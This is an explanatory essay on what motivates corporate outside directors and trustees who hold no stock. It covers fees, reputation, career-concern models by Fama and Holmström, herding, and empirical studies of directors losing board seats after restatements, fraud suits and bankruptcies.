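# Reputation, liability and career concerns as incentives for directors without equity

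## What does a director without stock stand to gain or lose?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee its management. In a large public company, managers run the business, while the directors choose the chief executive and other senior executives, judge their work, set their pay and replace them when necessary. The directors also approve major plans and oversee the accounts. Armour, Gordon and Min, in *Directors' Rewards*, call this function monitoring and date its modern form to the 1980s, when companies had grown so large that boards left operating decisions to managers.

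An outside director is a board member who is not an employee of the company. On the boards of large US companies, almost everyone except the chief executive is now an outside director. Outside directors usually have, or had, a full-time career elsewhere and serve on the board part-time. Yermack (2002), in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, estimates that a conscientious outside director spends about 250 hours a year on board work.

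A trustee here means a member of a body that holds power over a company for a stated purpose and not for personal gain, usually by appointing directors. Directors vote on the company's plans and can help dismiss its chief executive. Because trustees influence the company indirectly, by choosing those directors, they make fewer decisions that anyone can judge. For example, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, an AI developer, own no stock in the company, and they elect and remove a majority of its board.

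### Why economists wanted directors to own stock

In a large company, the shareholders mostly don't make the decisions, and their interests differ from those of the people who do. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. The study *Compensation of Outside Directors* defines them as the cost of writing and policing contracts among people with conflicting interests, plus the value lost because nobody can enforce such contracts completely. Boards exist partly to keep these costs down, but directors are agents too. A director who owns no stock loses nothing directly when the company's value falls, and gains little from the awkward task of questioning a chief executive.

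In *Director Compensation and the Management-Captured Board*, Elson considered the passive board the most significant problem in corporate America and proposed to fix it through directors' pay. According to the critique of fixed fees that Armour and colleagues summarise, a small fee gives directors little reason to make an effort, while a large one makes them want to keep their seats, and executives can influence how long they stay. Stock seemed to avoid both problems, because its value rises and falls with the company's and no executive has to approve the reward each year. A commission of the National Association of Corporate Directors took up the idea in 1995. By 1999 nearly two-thirds of companies included stock in directors' pay, and by 2016 an outside director of a large US public company could expect about $250,000 a year, some 60 per cent of it in stock.

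Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that outside directors work to build a reputation as experts in controlling other people's decisions, and that a board seat signals this expertise more credibly when the direct payment is small. On their account, a director without stock is normal, not defective. In *Rewarding Outside Directors*, Hamdani and Kraakman (2007) also object to stock itself, arguing that it can penalize directors for doing their job well, because uncovering misconduct usually lowers the share price.

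### What remains without it

A director without stock still has six motives: fees, re-election, seats on other boards, standing among peers, the risk of being sued, and belief in the company's purpose.

The most obvious thing a director without stock stands to gain or lose is the fee. On 2016 figures, the part of a director's pay that is not stock comes to roughly $100,000 a year. The amount does not depend on how the company fares or how hard the director works, so it is an incentive only because the director could lose it. In practice, then, wanting the fee and wanting to be re-elected are the same motive. That motive need not make directors more vigilant. Hamdani and Kraakman point out that any pay that accrues by the term encourages directors to avoid conflict, as long as the chief executive has some say in who stays. A director who leads a confrontation is also paid the same as the rest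 of the board but bears the consequences alone.

A reputation for competence helps a director win seats on other boards, if companies looking for directors can tell who is competent. Economists call the incentive to perform well now because others will judge one's ability from the result "career concerns", and their models set out when it should work. The value of standing among peers is harder to measure. Board service carries prestige, and a working group can make life unpleasant for a member who breaks ranks, as Hamdani and Kraakman observe. That pressure could fall on a director who never reads the board papers, but it could equally fall on one who asks too many questions.

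Directors can be sued for breaching their fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. The company suffers the harm from a breach and holds the claim. Because a board will seldom sue its own members, the law lets shareholders bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, often against its directors.

Several protections limit what a director personally pays in such a suit. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not review the content of a board's business decisions, and a careless director is at risk mainly when the board's procedure was grossly negligent or its silence about obvious wrongdoing suggests bad faith. An exculpation clause in the company's charter frees directors from paying damages for careless, but not disloyal, conduct. Indemnification is the company's promise to pay a director's legal costs and, within limits, damages.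 Directors' and officers' insurance, which the company usually buys, pays claims against its directors and executives. In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner define out-of-pocket liability as legal expenses or damages that the company, another source or an insurer does not fully pay. Outside directors have rarely had any, and Black and colleagues conclude that the main sanction against them is harm to reputation.

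A director or trustee may simply care whether the company fulfills its purpose. This motive differs from the others because nobody else supplies it or can withdraw it. Estimates of directors' incentives reasonably leave it out because it does not move with the share price.

The list of six motives leaves out the hope of private business with the company, such as a consulting contract, because few directors seem to get any. Yermack found that companies disclosed special contracts or similar personal benefits for only 1.6 per cent of directors in any given year.

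### What a billion-dollar loss costs one director

Outside directors of Fortune 500 companies (the largest US companies by revenue) gained or lost a total of about 11 cents for every $1,000 change in their company's value, according to Yermack (2004), the published version of the same paper. This total includes changes in pay, keeping or losing the seat, and seats on other boards. For comparison, Armour and colleagues cite an estimate of $24 per $1,000 for the chief executives of banks that went through the financial crisis.

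Some scholars have dismissed directors' incentives as economically meaningless because amounts like 11 cents per $1,000 change in firm value are so small. Yermack replies that the companies are very large, so a one-standard-deviation change in performance changed a director's wealth by about $285,000. The 11-cent figure matters more when a director is weighing a small decision, and the $285,000 figure when the fate of the whole company is at stake.

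The 11-cent figure combines every source of incentive, but the 2002 draft contains enough detail to separate them roughly. Yermack followed 734 outside directors through their first five years on Fortune 500 boards, which they joined between 1994 and 1996. He left out banks and electric utilities. The median newcomer owned 0.0004 per cent of the shares, worth $21,000. By the fifth year the median stake was 0.0047 per cent, worth $375,000, partly because companies paid directors in stock and options and partly because the market rose.

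The threat of losing the seat was weak. In a given year 4.6 per cent of outside directors left, against 13.8 per cent of chief executives. If a company's shares fell about 63 per cent relative to the market (100 per cent on the logarithmic scale that Yermack uses), the chance that a given outside director left rose by 2.2 percentage points, against 7.3 for the chief executive. For directors, the connection held only in their first two years of service. It is also unclear whether they were forced out, since a director may leave a failing company before being asked to. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, found that after an outside director's unexpected departure a company was almost 20 per cent more likely to restate its earnings and 35 per cent more likely to face a federal class action for securities fraud. They read this as evidence that directors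 foresee trouble and leave to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work. A director whose main asset is a reputation can leave early, which further weakens the threat of losing the seat.

The prospect of new board seats mattered more. Yermack estimated that an additional directorship was worth about $1 million, assuming a director would hold it for 10 to 15 years at nearly $100,000 a year. Directors whose companies beat the market by one standard deviation for two years running could expect about 0.2 more seats than they otherwise would.

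Now take a company worth $8 billion, which is about the size at which a stake of 0.0047 per cent is worth $375,000, and suppose that it loses $1 billion of its value while the market stands still. At 11 cents per $1,000, one director loses $110,000. The draft's figures allow the same loss to be built up from its parts:

| Source of the loss | Calculation | Loss to one director |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and options already held | 0.0047 per cent of $1 billion | $47,000 |
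| Seats on other boards | about 0.045 fewer seats, at $1 million each | $45,000 |
| The present seat | 0.3 points more risk of leaving, at $1 million | $3,000 |
| Sum | | $95,000 |

The sum is slightly less than Yermack's total, as expected, because it uses the median holding and leaves out smaller effects such as changes in the annual fee. For the median director, about half of the incentive comes from stock, nearly all the rest from the chance of other appointments, and almost none from keeping the seat. Without the stock, the loss is about $48,000, or $63,000 if the stock is subtracted from the published total instead. Both figures are less than the average retainer in the sample, the basic annual payment for serving on the board, which was $69,435.

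Even that is probably generous. The $45,000 is an average over many directors, most of whom would lose nothing and a few of whom would miss a very valuable seat. The statistical evidence for it is thin. Performance in the preceding year had a significant effect on new seats, but performance in the current year did not, and there was no significant effect over a director's first two or three years on the board. The value of $1 million also leaves out the hundreds of hours a year that the extra seat would take. Yermack judged that pay mattered much more than either new seats or removal, but he was considering the whole distribution, including the most successful tenth of companies, where 45 per cent of directors made over $1 million in five years from retainers and the growth of their stock and options. A director whose only prospect is another appointment has no chance of a comparable gain.

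All of these sums follow the company's market value, so they reflect harm to people outside the company only to the extent that it lowers the share price. Armour and colleagues cite oil spills and the wrongful marketing of prescription drugs as company failures whose costs fell largely on others, and they note how hard it is to set penalties that make the company bear such costs.

### Whether small sums matter

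Even a few thousand dollars may influence a well-off director. Adams and Ferreira (2008), in *Do directors perform for pay?*, studied directors' attendance at board meetings of publicly listed companies from 1996 to 2003. Many of these companies paid directors a fee for each meeting they attended, averaging roughly $1,000, which is trivial compared with directors' wealth. Directors were less likely to have attendance problems where the fee was higher. An earlier draft, Adams and Ferreira (2005), reports the same pattern in two data sets that do not overlap, with fees averaging about $1,200.

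The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns attendance, which is the easiest part of a director's work to see and the part the fee pays for. No company pays directors for each difficult question they ask. Companies that offer higher fees may also differ in other ways that bring directors to meetings, though Adams and Ferreira describe the result as robust. The result does show that a modest fee can get people who hardly need the money to do something specific and visible, which is more than the 11-cent calculation would suggest.

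Bank regulators press directors to attend meetings, which makes banks a useful comparison. In *Regulatory Pressure and Bank Directors' Incentives to Attend Board Meetings* (2008), Adams and Ferreira used the notices in which companies name directors who missed too many meetings. Despite the pressure, bank directors appeared to have worse attendance records than directors of nonfinancial companies, and their attendance varied with their incentives. A poor record did not make a director more likely to leave the board. This agrees with the $3,000 in the table, since directors' seats were fairly safe even if the company did badly or they missed meetings.

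Companies have moved away from paying directors by the meeting. A survey that Armour and colleagues cite found that by 2016, 41 per cent of large US companies paid members of the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) a flat additional retainer, with a median of $10,000. Only 21 per cent still paid them a fee for each meeting, and the remaining 38 per cent paid nothing extra for the work.

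## How could concern for future appointments make a director careful?

A director without stock has a flat retainer and a fairly safe seat, and so has little to fear from the company itself. Any discipline has to come mostly from other companies, which can offer the director another seat or choose someone else. Economists have argued since 1980 that the prospect of future seats can be enough to make a director careful. Their models show that this works only under certain conditions, some of which company directors meet poorly.

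### Settling up after the fact

A manager who owns the whole company bears the full loss from his own slackness. A hired manager can do less than he promised and still collect his wage. Fama (1980) argued in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* that the hired manager's future wages can still discipline him. Employers see how the company fared, revise their opinion of the manager, and raise or lower his later pay. If the resulting cuts add up to at least the damage he did, he gains nothing by slacking. Fama called this "ex post settling up", meaning settling up after the fact. The cuts can come from a later employer rather than the company that suffered the loss.

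Fama's argument needs three conditions. First, employers must be unsure of the manager's talent and his taste for an easy life, and must learn about both from his performance. Second, they must use what they learn rationally. Fama reads the evidence as showing that the stock market values companies sensibly, and he argues by analogy that employers value managers rationally too, though he allows that they may be worse at valuing people. Third, the resulting changes in the manager's pay must be large enough to remove the temptation to slack. Fama concedes that stating this last condition so generally amounts to assuming his conclusion.

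"Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm" (Fama, 1980) gives an example in which future wages make a manager bear the full effect of his past performance. His measured performance each year is an expected value, which drifts as his talent and tastes change, plus random noise. The fair wage is the best forecast of next year's performance, which is a weighted average of past results. The latest result has a weight of 1 − φ, the one before it φ(1 − φ), the one before that φ²(1 − φ), and so on, where φ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the noise. These weights sum to 1, so if interest rates are zero and he works for ever, each result eventually changes his total wages by its full amount. If he has only N years left, his wages reflect a share 1 − φᴺ of the result. With five years left, that share is 97 per cent at φ = 0.5 but only 41 per cent at φ = 0.9, so a manager near retirement can escape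 most of the effect of a bad year when the noise is high.

Fama's argument is mainly about managers. In one short passage on outside directors, he calls them "professional referees" of the competition among top managers and supposes that a market for their services will reward good refereeing. He ties this to "a state of advanced evolution" of such markets, so it is a conjecture about how they might develop. The mechanism also fits directors less well. A manager's wage can change a little every year, but *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (Levit and Malenko, 2014) points out that a company's outside directors usually all receive the same pay. Other companies therefore can't respond to a mediocre record by offering a director 5 per cent less, and can only decide whether to invite the director at all.

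Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, define decision control as approving and monitoring decisions, rather than proposing them and carrying them out. Directors want to be seen as experts in this control. Most outside directors manage other companies or hold senior posts in other complex organizations, and their value to employers depends mainly on their performance there. Serving on a board for a small fee is a credible sign of skill at decision control as long as a director's reputation falls sharply when control inside the company breaks down and an outsider has to take over.

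That last clause implies that directors should lose standing after such a breakdown, which can be tested. It also limits the theory's reach, because Fama and Jensen say that a takeover market exists only for companies whose shares anyone can buy. Observers of a nonprofit's board, or of a company whose shares do not trade, need some other sign that the directors have failed.

### Holmström's model step by step

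Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, turned Fama's idea into a model that yields the strength of the incentive. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in that paper, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. Applied to a director, the model works as follows.

1. Nobody knows how able the director is, and that includes the director. Everyone starts from the same estimate. The variance of ability measures how far off that estimate might be.
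2. The director decides how much effort to make. Effort is costly, and observers can't see it.
3. Observers see a result, which is the sum of ability, effort and luck.
4. Observers work out how much effort a sensible person in that position would make, and subtract it. What remains is ability plus luck.
5. They compare the remainder with their estimate of ability, and move the estimate part of the way towards it.
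6. The director's next position pays according to the new estimate.

The fraction in step 5 is the heart of the model:

weight = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of luck)

Suppose the variance of ability is 1 and the variance of luck is 3. Observers then give a surprise in results a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. If they expected a result of 10 and see 14, they raise their estimate of the director's ability by 1 point. If the variance of luck is 99 instead, the weight falls to 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01, and the same surprise raises the estimate by only 0.04.

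Extra effort that improves the result by 1 point raises the estimate of the director's ability by 0.25 points in the first case and 0.01 in the second. If each point of estimated ability brought $100,000 in later fees, the effort would earn the director $25,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second. A director might spend a weekend on the accounts for $25,000 but not for $1,000.

Observers in this model expect directors to make an effort and allow for it when judging their ability, so on average the effort does not improve anyone's reputation. Directors still have to make it, because observers would mistake the effects of less effort for a lack of ability.

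The model assumes that observers estimate a director's ability correctly from results, that future rewards follow this estimate, and that directors have no private knowledge of their own ability. Holmström reaches Fama's full settling up only in the special case where ability keeps drifting and the person neither discounts the future nor minds risk.

### What weakens the incentive

Luck is the most obvious problem, because a company's results depend on its customers, its rivals and the economy as well as its board. When a disaster is so rare that most directors never experience one, observers learn almost nothing about a director from its absence.

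The incentive also depends on how many years remain in the director's career, because reputation matters in each of them. The table shows the effect of a 1-point better result on the estimate of ability, summed over the remaining years. It assumes that ability is fixed, observers see one result a year and the director does not discount the future. The weight of the original result falls from 0.25 in the first year to 0.20 in the second, because observers then have two results to go on, and it keeps falling after that.

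| Years left in the market | Total effect, luck variance 3 | Total effect, luck variance 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.10 |

A total of 1 is full settling up, meaning that over time the director gains or loses as much as the result was worth. That takes seven years where results are fairly clear and about 170 years where luck has a variance of 99. Over a longer period, the incentive is stronger than full settling up. Fama also noticed this possibility, observing that a young economist's reputation can gain more from a good article than the article is worth to its publisher. However clear the results are, the incentive is zero for a director on a last board before retirement, who has no later employer to impress.

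A long record also weakens the incentive to be careful. If luck has a variance of 3, then after twenty results observers change their estimate of a director's ability by only about 0.04 for each point by which the next result differs from what they expected. An established director therefore has less to gain or lose from another year's results than a newcomer does, unless observers think that ability can fade.

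Directors also share the blame for a board's decisions. Holmström's model has one person and one result, but it extends easily to ten directors whose contributions add up. To an observer judging one of them, the abilities of the other nine are more luck. With a variance of 1 for each director's ability and 3 for luck itself, the weight the observer gives the result drops from 0.25 to 1 ÷ 13, or about 0.08. In practice a director's care affects their reputation even less, because a director who studies a proposal and changes sides may not change the outcome. On a board of nine, if the other eight vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the ninth vote decides the matter about 27 per cent of the time.

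Delay can weaken the incentive further. Suppose the damage from a decision shows only after eight years, and the director has ten years left in the market. Only two years of consequences remain, so the total in the table falls from 1.35 to 0.45, even if observers have seen nothing else in the meantime. In Fama's account, later employers can still hold the result against a director who has left the board. But they have to find out who sat on the board when it made the decision, and a director who foresaw trouble and left early, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues suspect many do, is harder to connect with the decision.

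Researchers can test several of these predictions without measuring ability or luck. Directors with many years ahead of them should work harder than those about to retire. A surprising result should change the prospects of a director with a short record more than those of a veteran. Directors should also take more care over work that outsiders can trace to them, such as the accounts if they sit on the audit committee. If the first prediction failed, that would count heavily against the model, because the incentive comes entirely from future appointments.

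Even strong career incentives can harm a company as well as help it. The person cares about the return on their reputation, which Holmström observes may be only weakly related to the company's financial return.

### Being wrong together

Career concerns can do harm by encouraging herding. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, some decision makers are more able than others, but nobody knows which. Able people see parts of the same truth, so they tend to agree, even when an unpredictable event proves them wrong. The less able see only noise. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, describes the consequence as a chance to share the blame.

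An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Directors A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of being able. An able director's private judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, and two able directors always reach the same judgement. A less able director is right half the time, by chance. A votes first, then B. Observers later learn which vote was right, and for the moment they assume that both directors voted according to their private judgement.

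| How B's vote turned out | Probability, to observers, that B is able |
|---|---|
| Right, and A voted the same way | 0.64 |
| Wrong, and A voted the same way | 0.53 |
| Right, and A voted the other way | 0.47 |
| Wrong, and A voted the other way | 0.20 |

B looks better after being wrong with A than after being right alone. Two able directors never disagree in this example, so any disagreement means that at least one of them was guessing, and observers can't be sure it was A. B therefore votes with A whatever B privately thinks. Observers soon realize this and learn nothing from B's vote, so their estimate of B stays at the original 0.50. That is better than 0.47 or 0.20, so B keeps following A, and the board loses a second opinion.

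In a comment on the article, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that, except in degenerate cases, herding occurs even when able people's mistakes are uncorrelated. Observers then judge B only on whether B was right, so B votes for whatever is more likely to prove right. If B's private judgement contradicts A's, the two cancel out, and even a slight prior leaning towards A's choice is enough to make B follow.

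Directors without stock are more prone than other directors to vote for a bad plan to protect their reputations. In the model, director B does this because B cares only about reputation. If B owned a large stake in the company, voting for a bad plan would cost B money, and that could outweigh the damage to B's reputation from dissent. The model also assumes that someone takes a position first, as a chief executive normally does by presenting a plan before the directors discuss it.

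Herding is difficult to test directly, because nobody can see the private judgement that a director suppressed. One director may also copy another for good reason, since the other's vote is evidence about the plan. A better test is how directors fare after their company fails. If the theory is right, directors whose company failed in the same way as many others should lose fewer seats than directors whose company failed alone, even when shareholders lost as much.

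### Choosing whom to please

The people who fill board seats may disagree with other observers about what makes a good director. Fama and Jensen themselves thought it natural for managers to nominate the outside directors when a company's internal controls work well. A director who hopes for more seats may therefore want a reputation for being easy to work with.

Levit and Malenko modelled this conflict in a draft of their 2016 article. Their model has two companies, each with its own board. Managers control both companies initially, and each board votes on whether to shift control to shareholders, for example by no longer letting the chief executive also chair the board. Outsiders see the outcome but not the individual votes. Each director privately leans towards managers or shareholders. Later, a company may lose a director for unrelated reasons, such as illness. Whoever controls that company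 chooses a replacement from the other company's board or from outside, and managers and shareholders each prefer directors who lean their way.

Directors who want a seat on another company's board consider who controls that company. Voting for shareholders improves their chance of getting the seat if shareholders probably control it, and harms that chance if managers probably do. Each board's decision also changes the incentives of the other board's directors, so the pattern can sustain itself.

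In Levit and Malenko's example, boards of nine decide by majority, and each company has a 20 per cent chance of needing a new director. When a second seat is worth 5 in the model's units, there is one possible outcome, in which shareholders gain control about 35 per cent of the time. When it is worth 50, there are three. In one, only about 5 per cent of directors vote for shareholders, in another about 98 per cent do, and in the third about half do. Directors have the same preferences in all three outcomes, which differ only in what directors expect other boards to do.

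In this model, a stronger concern for reputation makes directors tougher on managers only where shareholders already tend to have control. Elsewhere, it makes directors more compliant. A seat on a second board may also be worth more to a director than its fee. Levit and Malenko cite surveys in which directors rank prestige, useful connections, intellectual interest and power above pay. That makes the career motive stronger than fees alone would suggest, but it doesn't show whom directors want to please.

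For simplicity, the model assumes that directors are equally expert, so companies cannot choose them on that basis, and that directors lose nothing directly by opposing management. If outsiders can see individual votes, the extreme outcomes become more extreme, because each vote affects the director's own reputation. Disclosing dissent would then help where shareholders have more power than managers and do harm where managers have more.

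Levit and Malenko draw several testable predictions from the model:

- Directors with a record of siding with shareholders should gain seats at companies where shareholders are strong and lose them where managers are.
- Disclosure of dissent should strengthen oversight where other boards are strong and weaken it where they are weak. The United States and China both introduced such rules in 2004.
- Limits on the number of seats a person may hold should have the opposite effect, because they make reputation less valuable. By 2012, 74 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had such limits, up from 27 per cent in 2006.

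They consider the existing evidence mixed on whether companies reward directors for standing up to managers. Mixed results are to be expected if studies count all new board seats together, regardless of who controls the companies offering them. They also tentatively suggest that the United States may be in the outcome that favours managers, because companies with large boards there tend to have weak oversight. If so, the American disclosure rule would have made directors more compliant.

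Lel and Miller (2015), in a paper also titled *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, compared countries and found that where the law protects investors well, a reputation for siding with shareholders helps a director obtain board seats. This finding supports the central idea, but countries with strong investor protection differ from others in many ways that could also affect appointments.

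The model has only two audiences for a director's reputation, managers and shareholders, because only they fill board seats. A director known for protecting people outside the company would benefit from that reputation only if someone who valued it also appointed directors.

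## Do outside directors lose board seats after fraud or failure?

Fama and Jensen's theory implies that a breakdown of control inside a company damages its directors' reputations. Reputation is hard to observe, but board seats are public, so researchers have tested the idea by counting directors' seats before and after a failure. The counts reflect the market for directors, the process by which companies choose, keep and drop board members.

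Most of these studies start from either a fraud lawsuit or a restatement, which is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Restatements suit these studies well because the company admits the error, the announcement has a date, and one board committee was responsible for overseeing the accounts.

### After a company corrects its accounts

Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, followed the outside directors of 409 US companies that announced restatements between 1997 and 2001. He started with 794 announcements listed by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, and removed repeat restatements, foreign companies and companies without enough data.

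The correction lowered reported earnings at 264 of the 409 companies, which suggests that their original accounts were too optimistic, and raised them at 69. The other 76 made technical restatements, which follow from events such as a new accounting rule and do not imply improper accounting. Over two days, share prices fell by an average of 13.1 per cent after downward restatements and 4.7 per cent after upward ones, and hardly moved after technical ones.

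Srinivasan counted the outside directors who left the board within three years. He also counted the seats they lost on the boards of other listed companies, net of any they gained. Many companies elect directors to three-year terms, so everyone who stayed faced re-election at least once.

| Group | Companies | Outside directors who left within three years | Net loss of seats on other boards |
|---|---|---|---|
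| Restated earnings downwards | 264 | 48.1% | 25% |
| Similar companies with no restatement | 264 | 33.1% | 12% |
| Restated earnings upwards | 69 | 27.8% | 4% (not significant) |
| Technical restatement | 76 | 18.6% | No significant change |

In the three years before a downward restatement, 13.5 per cent of the outside directors left the board. Afterwards the rate was more than three times as high. Directors in this group held an average of 1.28 seats on other boards when the company announced the restatement and 0.97 three years later.

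### What the comparison rules out

Companies that restate their earnings downwards are often already in trouble. In Srinivasan's sample, the median such company's shares trailed the market by more than a fifth. Directors also leave struggling companies whose accounts are correct, so the 48 per cent turnover alone is weak evidence of the restatement's effect.

Srinivasan therefore matched each of the 264 restating companies with one that had not restated. He chose the company closest in size among those in the same industry whose shares had performed within 25 per cent of the restating company's. For 22 companies he found no such match and used the closest performer in a broader industry group. At the matched companies, 33.1 per cent of the outside directors left. If 13.5 per cent is the normal rate, about 20 points of the 35-point rise are associated with poor performance and about 15 with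 the restatement.

Pairing each restating company with one that did not restate removes differences in industry, size and share performance. It may also hide part of any penalty for directors. The restatement itself lowers the share price, and part of that penalty presumably works through the fall, but the paired company's shares fell about as far for some other reason.

Restating companies also replaced their chief executives more often than their partners did (56 per cent against 27 per cent), and directors often leave when the chief executive does. To check whether this explained the gap, Srinivasan looked at the 51 pairs in which both companies had changed chief executive. In these pairs, 58.6 per cent of outside directors left the restating companies and 44.4 per cent left their partners. The gap is still 14 points, so changes of chief executive explain little of it.

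The design has two other weaknesses. Srinivasan had to leave out 187 companies that merged or left the stock exchange, because they stopped publishing the documents he needed. He thinks penalties were probably harshest at these companies. If so, his figures are too low, although a director who loses a seat in an ordinary merger hasn't been punished. Comparing companies also can't show why an individual director left.

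Comparing directors on the same board avoids some of these problems, since their company's share price, chief executive and publicity are the same. Audit committee members, unlike other outside directors, were directly responsible for the accounts. On average, they were no more likely than the others to leave the restating company, but the difference grew with the seriousness of the error. When the restatement covered five more quarters, the chance of leaving rose by about 5 percentage points for other outside directors and 10 for audit committee members. When it covered six more quarters, audit committee members lost an additional 0.36 seats on other boards, and other outside directors lost an additional 0.18.

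A restatement can reflect well or badly on an audit committee, which is responsible for both preventing errors and finding them. Its members lose more seats as the error grows, which would not happen if observers gave the committee credit for finding the error. This pattern also fits the prediction from Holmström's model that career incentives are stronger for work that outsiders can trace to a particular person.

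Directors who left a restating company lost about 0.36 more seats on other boards than those who stayed. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that busy directors give up other seats to make time for the heavy extra work a restatement creates, especially for the audit committee. If that were the reason, the directors who stayed should have given up the most seats.

A director who was also chief executive of another public company lost about a quarter of a seat less than other directors. Fama and Jensen would expect this, since a chief executive's value to employers depends mainly on how well their own company performs. Directors with financial expertise lost slightly more seats, perhaps because observers expected more of them.

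### After a lawsuit for fraud

Investors who bought shares at a price inflated by misleading information can sue together in a securities class action. Unlike a derivative suit, which seeks damages for the company, a class action seeks damages for the investors. It is an accusation, so it is weaker evidence of failure than a restatement.

Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, studied fraud suits from 1998 to 2002. Three years after the suit, 83 per cent of directors were still on the board of the sued company. The 17 per cent departure rate is close to normal and much lower than the rate Srinivasan found after downward restatements. However, outside directors lost a significant number of seats on other boards, and more when the allegations were more serious or they had more responsibility for preventing fraud.

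The companies that had been sued mostly kept their directors, but those directors lost seats at other companies, which is consistent with Fama's theory. Fich and Shivdasani also found that directors were more likely to lose seats at companies with stronger governance, and that the value of those companies rose when the directors left. This fits Levit and Malenko's view that the value of a reputation depends on who controls the companies offering seats.

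Brochet and Srinivasan (2013), in *Accountability of independent directors*, separated the directors whom investors sued from the other members of the same boards. They collected 921 suits filed against large and medium-sized US companies from 1996 to 2010. They could identify the board at the time of filing for 805 of the suits, and these boards had 5,461 independent directors. Only 11 per cent of the independent directors at sued companies were defendants. The study paired each sued company with one that had not been sued but was similar in size, industry, performance and risk of being sued.

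| | Defendants | Other independent directors of sued companies | Directors of similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the board within about two years | 22.4% | 13.3% | 15.2% |
| Average share of votes withheld at re-election | 10.5% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Received a negative recommendation from ISS | 23.9% | 7.3% | 5.8% |

Directors named as defendants still received almost 90 per cent of votes on average, so shareholders were expressing displeasure more than removing anyone. After allowing for other differences between directors, Brochet and Srinivasan found that being a defendant raised the chance of leaving the board by 3.6 percentage points. The effect came from suits that ended in a settlement. When a court dismissed the suit, defendants were no more likely to leave than their colleagues.

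Directors of sued companies also lost seats on other boards, but defendants fared no worse there than colleagues whom investors had not sued. Shareholders of those other companies did not withhold more votes from either group. Brochet and Srinivasan conclude that investors do not impose this reputational penalty. The remaining explanations are that nominators dropped these directors or that the directors chose to leave.

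Being a defendant is also a poor measure of fault. Lawyers told Brochet and Srinivasan that independent directors who are defendants press managers to settle sooner and for more money. Settlements were about 9 per cent larger for each additional director among the defendants. Investors were more likely to sue directors who had sold shares, even when the sales were no larger than usual, but were not more likely to sue directors after a bigger fall in the share price. If other companies understand these tactics, they have reason to treat defendants the same as the rest of the board.

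### Why one study found the opposite

By contrast, Helland (2006), in *Reputational Penalties and the Merits of Class-Action Securities Litigation*, found that directors accused of fraud in class actions went on to gain more board positions than they lost. The result held under several ways of counting positions. He found signs of a penalty only when the settlement was among the largest 25% of settlements or when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had started a case.

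Differences in study period do not explain the disagreement well. Helland's study covers 1994 to 2002, which includes the 1998 to 2002 suits that Fich and Shivdasani studied. Attitudes did change after 2002, when the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave boards more responsibility for the accounts. Like Fich and Shivdasani, Brochet and Srinivasan found no unusual turnover at the sued companies as a whole for suits from 1998 to 2002, but they found more after 2002. However, Helland's result concerns all of a director's seats, and Brochet and Srinivasan found only limited evidence that losses on other boards grew after 2002. According to their summary of Romano (1991), more directors left sued companies than similar ones in suits from the late 1960s to 1987, so these penalties were not new.

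The seriousness of the cases explains more. Only 55 per cent of the suits in Brochet and Srinivasan's sample ended in a settlement, so an average over all suits includes many weak claims. In *Securities fraud and corporate board turnover*, Baum, Bohn and Chakraborty (2016) found that more directors left after a settlement than after a dismissal, and that outside directors' departures depended most on the outcome. Romano found higher turnover than at similar companies only after settled suits. Helland's two exceptions also involve serious cases.

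The restatements Srinivasan studied were serious cases. Of the 264 companies that restated downwards, investors sued 135 and the SEC took action against 61. Helland and Srinivasan can therefore both be right about the cases they studied.

Counting methods could also affect the results. The net change in directors' seats depends partly on what would have happened anyway. Successful mid-career directors add seats, older ones give them up, and even directors at Srinivasan's comparison companies lost 12 per cent of their other seats in three years. A gain in seats after an accusation is a reward only if similar directors gained fewer.

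These differences do not fully explain the disagreement. Fich and Shivdasani found that directors lost other board seats after fraud suits in general, as did Brochet and Srinivasan, while Helland found that they gained seats. There is good evidence that directors lose seats after a serious, proven failure, but it is still unclear whether they do after an ordinary suit.

### Bankruptcy, backdating and executives

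Directors lose more seats after a bankruptcy than after a restatement. According to Srinivasan's summary, Gilson (1990) found that only 46 per cent of directors remained after a bankruptcy reorganization, and that those who left held a third fewer other seats three years later. Much of the turnover on the bankrupt company's board may have nothing to do with blame, since creditors often take over the company and want their own people on the board. Creditor control is a weaker explanation for the loss of seats at other companies.

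Option backdating is a narrower kind of misconduct in which a company pretends to have granted stock options on an earlier day when its share price was low, making the options more valuable to the executives who receive them. Ertimur, Ferri and Maber (2012) compared members of the committee that sets executives' pay with other directors of the same companies, and Brochet and Srinivasan report that the committee members received fewer votes. This comparison has the same advantage as Srinivasan's comparison of audit committee members with their colleagues, and the result again shows shareholders blaming the committee responsible.

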